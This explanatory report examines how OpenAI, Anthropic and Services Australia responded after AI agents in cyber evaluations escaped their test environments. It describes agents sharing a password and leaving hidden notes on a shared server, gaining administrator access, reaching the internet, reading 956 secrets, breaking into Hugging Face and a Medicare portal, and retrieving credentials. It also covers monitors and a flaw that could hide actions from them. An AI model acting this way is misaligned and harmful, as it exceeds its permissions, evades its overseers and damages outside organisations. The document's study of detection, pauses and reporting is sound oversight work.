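| 20 July | Evidence from Hugging Face matched OpenAI's own | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all |

The shared server supplied agents with software packages. The agents had discovered that they could also leave notes for one another on it, and it became the message board.

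The account of May and June comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a separate analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Their analysis therefore can't confirm what staff knew when they received the earlier warnings.

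### Two warnings before the outage

The team that noticed the internet access in May had evidence that a safeguard had failed. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether the team told anyone, could have stopped the run, or realised at the time that the access was forbidden. Some runs were allowed to use the web through a controlled service, so internet access wasn't alarming in itself. If the team knew that this run was supposed to be offline, it had enough reason to pause the run until someone found out how the agent had got online, even without foreseeing an attack on another company.

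The alert on 27 June reached people whose job was to respond, and they found that agents were using the message board and had used the server to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI doesn't say who received this advice, who made the final decision or what reasons the staff gave. A test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have taken what the agents did for a normal part of the test.

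A timeline that OpenAI put together two months later shows that agents had gained administrator access to the server on 26 June, the day before the alert. Responders apparently didn't discover this until 5 July, so it would be unfair to judge them by the timeline.

As with disconnecting the mail server, whether the evidence they did have justified a pause depends partly on how the disruption from a false alarm compares with the harm a pause might prevent. The responders had already traced this alert to real activity by agents, so it deserved more concern than an alert nobody had examined. Pausing only that run would also have been less disruptive than stopping all the tests. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff were handling, so outsiders can't tell how unusual this one looked.

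OpenAI accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It explains that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. For example, a security specialist might have regarded the message board as harmless misuse of a server, while a researcher who studies whether models follow their developers' intentions might have found it alarming but never seen the alert.

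Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is harsher, saying OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. An earlier response might not have prevented the break-in, since the response in early July didn't.

### The restart on 7 July

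The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the outage found an unauthorised user account and other changes that suggested an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline on 5 July. This decision was easier than the one in June because the evidence was stronger and the server had already stopped working.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By then OpenAI had stopped giving new runs the password that agents had shared, blocked the server functions they had exploited, and restricted the requests they could send. It had also reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. The timeline lists three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, all of which failed. Anyone who saw those records could reasonably have concluded that the repair worked, though they might also have wondered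 why something was still trying to get out. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI doesn't say who decided to resume the tests or what conditions the restart had to meet. It does say that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, lists deleting the agents' messages among the repairs. So people in the company knew about the board, but the leaders either hadn't heard of it or didn't see why it mattered.

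Without that information, the incident looked like a security hole in a server, and the repairs were a sensible response, but they left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later activity while the message board was in use, and on 8 July agents running that model found a new way to leave notes on the rebuilt server.

The tasks hadn't changed either. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents stuck on a task that may have been impossible had a strong reason to look for another way to score. The leaders didn't have these figures on 7 July, but if they had known about the board, they could have asked what the agents were using it for and restarted only a few runs at first, with someone watching closely.

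### Five and a half hours on 19 July

No one at OpenAI received a warning during the break-in, so nobody had a decision to make. The company already had software that monitored a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it acts, but had focused this monitoring more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research runs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

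The alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The delay mattered because the agents were still active and, according to the timeline's entry for 14:43, read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

OpenAI doesn't say when a person first read the alert or how responders spent those hours. It connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so responders may have needed much of the time to find out which runs were responsible. Authority to stop a run is of limited use until someone knows which run to stop, unless they are also allowed to stop everything.

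On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigators had found. Willison recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and that OpenAI realised the attacker was its own agents.

Stopping all the models required knowing everything that was running, and it took longer than blocking the evaluation. By 23 July staff had reported that every run involving the research model's family had shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version and shut that down too.

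### Who can stop a run under the new rules

OpenAI's report describes a new protocol for incidents in which models act against their developers' intentions. Much of the protocol had not yet been implemented in August.

| Part of the protocol | What it is meant to settle | What the report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around restrictions or unauthorised coordination between agents | The severity levels, which OpenAI was still developing |
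| Escalation | How warnings from software or employees reach the right people | The exact route |
| Ownership | Which teams must take part, including security and safety staff | The full list of teams |
| Decision rights | Who may pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration | The people or roles that hold each right |

Under the report's monitoring plans, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it pages someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the paged teams can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

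The new rule reverses the default that applied in June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, a run should pause unless staff can show that the alarm is false. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would probably have required a pause. They could still have avoided one by calling the activity normal for a hacking test, so it helps that the triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents.

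If notification and review had both met their targets on 19 July, they would have been finished by 13:03, 100 minutes before the time listed in the timeline for the stolen secrets. The responders would still have had to find the right runs, or pause many at once.

The rule also needs to cover cases where nobody responds to a page. OpenAI said in August that it was working on software to end an evaluation in such cases. Until that software exists, an evaluation can continue because the person on call is asleep.

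OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and gives no false-alarm rate with it. A page also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop the evaluation, since they had an alert on 27 June too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

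### Pauses and conditions from August to December

| Pause | What stopped | Condition for restarting | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of models intended for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned training run for longer | For the largest run, more evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and some internal use of its most capable models | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place | Training resumed on 1 October |
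| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Still on hold on 3 December |

The August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes OpenAI moving resources into safety at the same time. According to the statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, OpenAI would use smaller training runs to check the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards before starting the largest run. These checks are a better basis for a restart than repairing a server alone, because they also test the models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the restart date.

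Other work restarted piece by piece. In an August post, OpenAI said that many runs involving Astra, its next model, would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, and that it would move safety research first. This approach lets useful work resume without OpenAI having to decide to restart everything at once.

OpenAI had already restarted another project more carefully. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways. Before restoring limited access, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor.

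According to OpenAI, the new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the work well but also wants it finished, so a severe alert should probably go to someone else.

### A delayed stop in September

In September an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff had to stop the run manually about two and a half hours later. The run should have stopped automatically, and OpenAI said that because it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

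Two and a half hours is five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August for ruling out a false alarm, though it isn't clear from NDTV's account whether that deadline applied to this alert. The reviewer's acknowledgement showed that someone had seen the alert, but it didn't record a decision to stop or continue. Staff may also have assumed that software designed to stop dangerous runs would have stopped this one if necessary. A better alert would require the reviewer to choose between "pause" and "false alarm" rather than just acknowledge the alert.

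OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months and, as its headline suggests, links it to separate incidents involving US government websites. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

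"Confident" is a loose condition because OpenAI itself decides when it is met. The company's actions before restarting are more informative. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to look for ways out of its own test environments. The models escaped from some of these environments and found routes to the internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In July it had closed the holes that agents had already used, whereas this time it also searched for new ones.

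The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be a route that is hard to exploit, or one that the monitors would see. If agents used a route that the monitors could see, safety would again depend on how quickly people responded.

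Outside checks covered only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The public learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened, so outsiders couldn't question the decision beforehand.

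### A stop within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research runs. Every run has an identifying number, and the software that operates the model checks with the system before it produces more output. Once someone stops a run, the model produces no more output for it, even if the rest of the research program keeps going. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself fails, so the default on failure is to hold.

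The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the instruction. NDTV doesn't report how much of September's two and a half hours staff spent deciding and how much they spent on the manual shutdown. The new system would have prevented most of the delay if the shutdown took most of that time, but little of it if staff spent two hours deciding whether to stop the run. The system also can't undo anything an agent has already done, such as copying a password to another company's server.

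OpenAI now requires an approved safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, for research runs that use agents. This gives people a chance to object before a run begins. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used the kill switch or how many false alarms have stopped a run. Those figures would help show whether staff use their power to stop runs and whether they use it too readily.

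### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it acted after the harm and stopped the kinds of work that seemed most dangerous.

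Anthropic announced its next pause on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff into safety work and said it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

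Stopping before a run begins avoids some of the problems OpenAI faced in July, since no agents are active while people decide. But Anthropic's condition for starting is also vague. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. That could mean training starts in January unless someone objects, or that training waits until someone confirms the safeguards are good enough. These two readings would lead to different decisions if the evidence in January were mixed.

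Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait is easy to check, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned enough about the model. Its value therefore depends on what staff test in those two weeks and whether a bad result can extend it.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's delay was still in force on 3 December, though smaller research runs continued. OpenAI's leaders had responded to Amodei by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

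Both companies still decide for themselves when to stop and restart. Amodei wants US law to require a risk assessment before each training run and before a company uses a model internally, as well as public reports of serious incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never did so with the research model responsible for most of the break-in. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though it notified Australia late.

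## The Medicare portal breach: how a warning reached people who could act

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records for other organisations whose systems its agents had entered without permission. One was Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance programme, Medicare. An OpenAI agent had got into the agency's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September.

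On 23 November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to build a timeline of who learned what and when.

### The break-in

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of its tasks was to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

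It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which gives researchers aggregate figures, and found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It did not need an account or password. This happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in San Francisco, so reports give both dates.

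Services Australia did not notice the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the agency might not have discovered it without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

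### From San Francisco to the prime minister's office

All times below are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date and time | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 29 days |
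| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Security staff find the email | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the flaw is real | About 3 days |
| 15 September | Testers confirm the flaw, and executives agree to take the portal offline | About 1 day |
| 15 September, 5.26 p.m. | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's digital intelligence agency, learns of the breach | Same day |
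| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The portal goes offline | 34 minutes |
| 17 September | The agency's head of information security briefs the minister's advisers | 2 days |
| 19 September | The minister's team informs the prime minister's office | 2 days |

The warning took 92 days from the breach to reach people who could act. OpenAI didn't find the breach for the first 54 days. It began its review only after the Hugging Face incident in July, and had to search billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI attributes the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The case may have spent some of that time waiting, since OpenAI was finding cases at many other organisations in the same review.

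The portal went offline another 135 hours after the email arrived. If Monday's testing began at 9 a.m., those hours divide as follows.

| Stage | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Email unread in the inbox | 35.5 | 26% |
| From the first reading to Monday morning | 66.8 | 49% |
| Testing the flaw, deciding and shutting down | 33.0 | 24% |

About three quarters of the time therefore passed before anyone tested the flaw. Staff may have done some work over the weekend, because they started sorting and assessing the report on Friday afternoon. But the agency's security operations centre works around the clock, and its analysts, who worked on the case on Monday night, could perhaps have started on Friday night.

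Testers confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, and the portal was offline by 6 p.m. that day. A tighter deadline for the executives' decision would have saved a few hours at most, while reading the email on Thursday morning and testing the flaw immediately could have saved several days.

### The tip-off inbox

OpenAI sent its email at 9.42 a.m. San Francisco time, which was 2.42 a.m. on Thursday in eastern Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that staff checked the inbox only once a day. A daily check should still have found the message within 24 hours. Unless Thursday's check happened before the email arrived, either nobody looked that day or whoever did missed it.

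An inbox like this is a sensible place for an outside researcher to report a security flaw, because the people who read it know how to get flaws fixed. But OpenAI also had to report that its own model had already used the flaw to get in. OpenAI included this in the email but described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and on Monday the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". OpenAI might have got a faster response by writing in the subject line that its model had entered the agency's server in June.

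OpenAI also had access to much more senior people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Altman may not have known about the breach then, but OpenAI could still have asked Marles's office whom to call. Albanese called the manner of the notification unacceptable. Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had learned to use "all the right channels", so that several parts of government hear about an incident.

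Even with a better channel, the recipient would still need to acknowledge the warning. A grid operator who gets no reply to an order has to try something else. A company reporting a break-in could follow the same rule and phone if nobody replied within four hours, so that the warning would no longer depend on how often the recipient checked an inbox.

### Checking the facts before telling anyone

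Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations. There is a reasonable case for waiting. Some activity that looks like a break-in turns out to be harmless, and the material that OpenAI's agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. A false warning wastes the recipient's time, and repeated false warnings would make later warnings easier to ignore.

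But Services Australia was better placed to check. It had the server and the logs, and its testers confirmed the flaw within two days of starting. OpenAI could study what its agent had done but would have needed the agency's help to learn much about the server.

The message was still inaccurate after the extra month. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In a statement published on 28 September and quoted by IT-Online, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials.

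Meanwhile, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. In HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The comparison is very rough, but even if the true figure were a week, 29 days would be a long time to keep quiet about the flaw.

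Kwon now says it is "better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI could do this by sending two messages. The first, sent within a day of the discovery, would give the server, the time, what the agent seems to have done, what OpenAI hasn't checked, and a phone number. The agency could then take a simple precaution while both sides investigated, and a later message would correct the details.

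Services Australia also put checking first. On 19 September someone from the minister's office asked McDonald whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. He said it hadn't, because staff had first focused on "verification, mitigation and hunt", meaning confirming the flaw, repairing it and searching for other traces of the intruder. He offered to contact the institute the following week.

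His reasons are stronger than OpenAI's. Anyone can write to a public inbox, so some reports will be mistaken or fake, and people repairing a system have little time to brief others. But the agency could have asked ASD on Friday, without waiting for proof, to find out whether the email was genuine. Instead, ASD heard four days after staff first read the email, and contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day.

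### Why "low impact" was the wrong guide

When the testers confirmed the flaw, the agency escalated the incident but marked its impact as "low". A written submission to the minister on 18 September repeated the rating. It said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted patient records, personal information, credentials or data, and that the breach had no regulatory implications.

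This closely follows OpenAI's email, and on the same day the agency's staff were still checking logs to see whether the model had done more than OpenAI had reported. The rating therefore relied heavily on the account of the company whose model had broken in. Taken literally, the submission went further than the email, which said the model had read internal program files and settings.

"Low" was a defensible measure of harm. The portal held no individual medical records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the amount of data lost is a poor guide to who else needs to know about a breach.

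| Question | What the agency could say on 15 September | Who might need to know |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder take? | Some internal files but, according to OpenAI, no personal records | The portal's owner |
| How much control did it have? | It could make the server carry out instructions without a password | The security team and ASD |
| Did anyone detect it? | No, for almost three months | Whoever oversees monitoring across government |
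| Could it have happened elsewhere? | Unknown | Other agencies with public data portals |
| Has this happened before? | Not in Australia, as far as anyone knew | The AI Safety Institute and ministers |

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. When the government announced the breach on 24 September, Marles said that the agents' activity on three other websites appeared "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI said its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system, though it was unclear whether the information was meant to be public. An early rating should therefore have a date by which someone reconsiders it.

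The low rating didn't delay containment, since the portal went offline the same day. Ministers may have heard about the breach later because of it, though the timeline doesn't prove this. McDonald briefed the minister's advisers at a regular catch-up. The minister responded by requesting an "urgent formal meeting", so she evidently thought the matter more important than the rating suggested.

An agency could avoid this by rating harm and novelty separately and escalating according to the higher rating. Ministers would then receive some reports about incidents that turn out to be trivial. To limit these reports, the rule could cover only incidents that are the first of their kind or may affect several agencies.

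### Who took the portal offline

Executives at Services Australia, who aren't named in the timeline, agreed to take the portal offline. They knew that testers had confirmed the flaw, and they discussed what a shutdown would interrupt. They didn't yet have the results of the log review or the further details that ASD requested from OpenAI the next day. ASD heard about the breach 34 minutes before the portal went offline, so the executives may have decided without its advice. The minister didn't approve the shutdown, because her office didn't learn of the breach until two days later.

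This was a sensible level for the decision because researchers can usually wait a few days for statistics, and the agency could restore the portal if the alarm proved false. Requiring a minister's approval would only have kept the flaw open longer.

It is harder to say whether someone should have acted on Friday. Suppose a weekend offline would have cost researchers A$5,000 in lost work, and another break-in would have cost A$500,000 to investigate and repair. Shutting down on Friday would then have been worthwhile if there was more than a 1% chance that an intruder would use the flaw before Monday. Nobody could have estimated that chance precisely. But if the analyst on duty had had standing authority to take non-essential websites offline after a credible report, someone would at least have considered doing so.

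The day after the shutdown, executives began discussing repairs and the portal's eventual retirement. Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to data.gov.au, the government's newer and better-protected site. If the old portal never returns, the agency won't have to decide whether it is safe to restart.

### Reporting deadlines in the EU, California and New York

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, adds specific periods that start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. These include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for some other serious harms. Fortune (2026) gives Article 55's deadlines as 15 days for serious incidents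 and two days for the most severe, but the article itself doesn't specify those periods.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours, starting roughly when they conclude that a reportable incident has occurred.

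All these laws define incidents narrowly. The EU's definition centres on death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. California's covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's is largely the same as California's. An intrusion into a statistics portal that exposed no personal records probably fits none of them. The EU duty also wouldn't have covered this model, because OpenAI hadn't released it.

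Fortune wrote in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California had a reporting law by then, but it defines reportable incidents narrowly enough that Fortune may still be right about cases like this one. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked, but wouldn't say when.

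### OpenAI's own disclosure periods

OpenAI published its own timetable on 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which a model acts against its goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for larger investigations.

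The Medicare breach would probably have counted as a larger investigation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), these investigations are particularly for complex cases involving third parties, and would have included the Hugging Face break-in. The cases that most affect outsiders are therefore the least likely to have a publication date.

Such cases should be published later because describing a flaw before its owner has fixed it can help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a private warning, which the owner needs in order to fix the flaw. OpenAI could set a short deadline for telling the victim and leave the publication date open.

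The new timetable also worried the minister's office. On 18 September a staff member who had read about it asked McDonald whether OpenAI was about to announce the Medicare breach. He planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

### Applying the deadlines to this case

The following dates assume that each deadline is counted from 12 August. The actual deadlines may have been slightly earlier, because OpenAI had documented the breach by that day and could have known about it sooner.

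| Rule | Period | Date | Why it probably wouldn't have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 14 August | The breach didn't seriously disrupt critical infrastructure |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | The law isn't in force, and its definition is too narrow |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | The model wasn't on the market, and the harm was probably too small |
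| OpenAI, straightforward case | 6 business days | 20 August | OpenAI hadn't yet published its framework, and the case was complex |
| EU code, other serious harm | 15 days | 27 August | As for a cybersecurity breach |
| California | 15 days | 27 August | The breach caused no injury or catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI, minor investigation | 12 business days | 28 August | As for a straightforward case |
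| OpenAI, larger investigation | None | None | This track fits best but sets no date |

OpenAI's email came 13 days after the latest of these dates. Meeting the legal deadlines might not have helped Services Australia, because the reports go to regulators in Europe, California or New York. For example, an official in California could have known about the flaw on 27 August, before Services Australia did.

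The legal reporting deadlines also run only from when the developer discovers the incident, so none of them would have shortened the first 54 days. A company that never searches its records may never face a deadline, and it avoids the expense of searching. OpenAI says its review costs more than US$500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 specialised processors. A reporting deadline without a duty to search for incidents would therefore favour companies that don't search.

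### Australia's proposed rules

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory AI safety and security rules, with a new regulator to enforce them. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, explains that developers of the most advanced models would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly". The announcement included no draft law, no start date and no thresholds for which companies the rules would cover. In July the government had said it expected to introduce legislation on AI standards in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

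The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. They include considering a deadline for reporting harmful model behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. Unlike the laws in Europe and the US, such a requirement could plainly cover the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the government also wants companies to inform the affected parties, but that it is unclear how long companies would have to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

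Companies will also want to know what the government may do with their reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a suggested offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. A company that fears prosecution has an incentive to let its lawyers study an incident for weeks before it tells anyone. HeadTopics expects companies that report on time to get some protection from penalties, but Piper Alderman points out that the announcement doesn't limit how authorities may use what a company discloses.

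The review's recommendations include clarifying when agencies must report and escalate incidents themselves, because a deadline for developers wouldn't speed up a warning once it reached the government. The government hasn't released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

If Australia had chosen a 72-hour reporting deadline and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by Saturday 15 August, 26 days before it did. An email sent to the same inbox that Saturday could still have gone unread until Monday.
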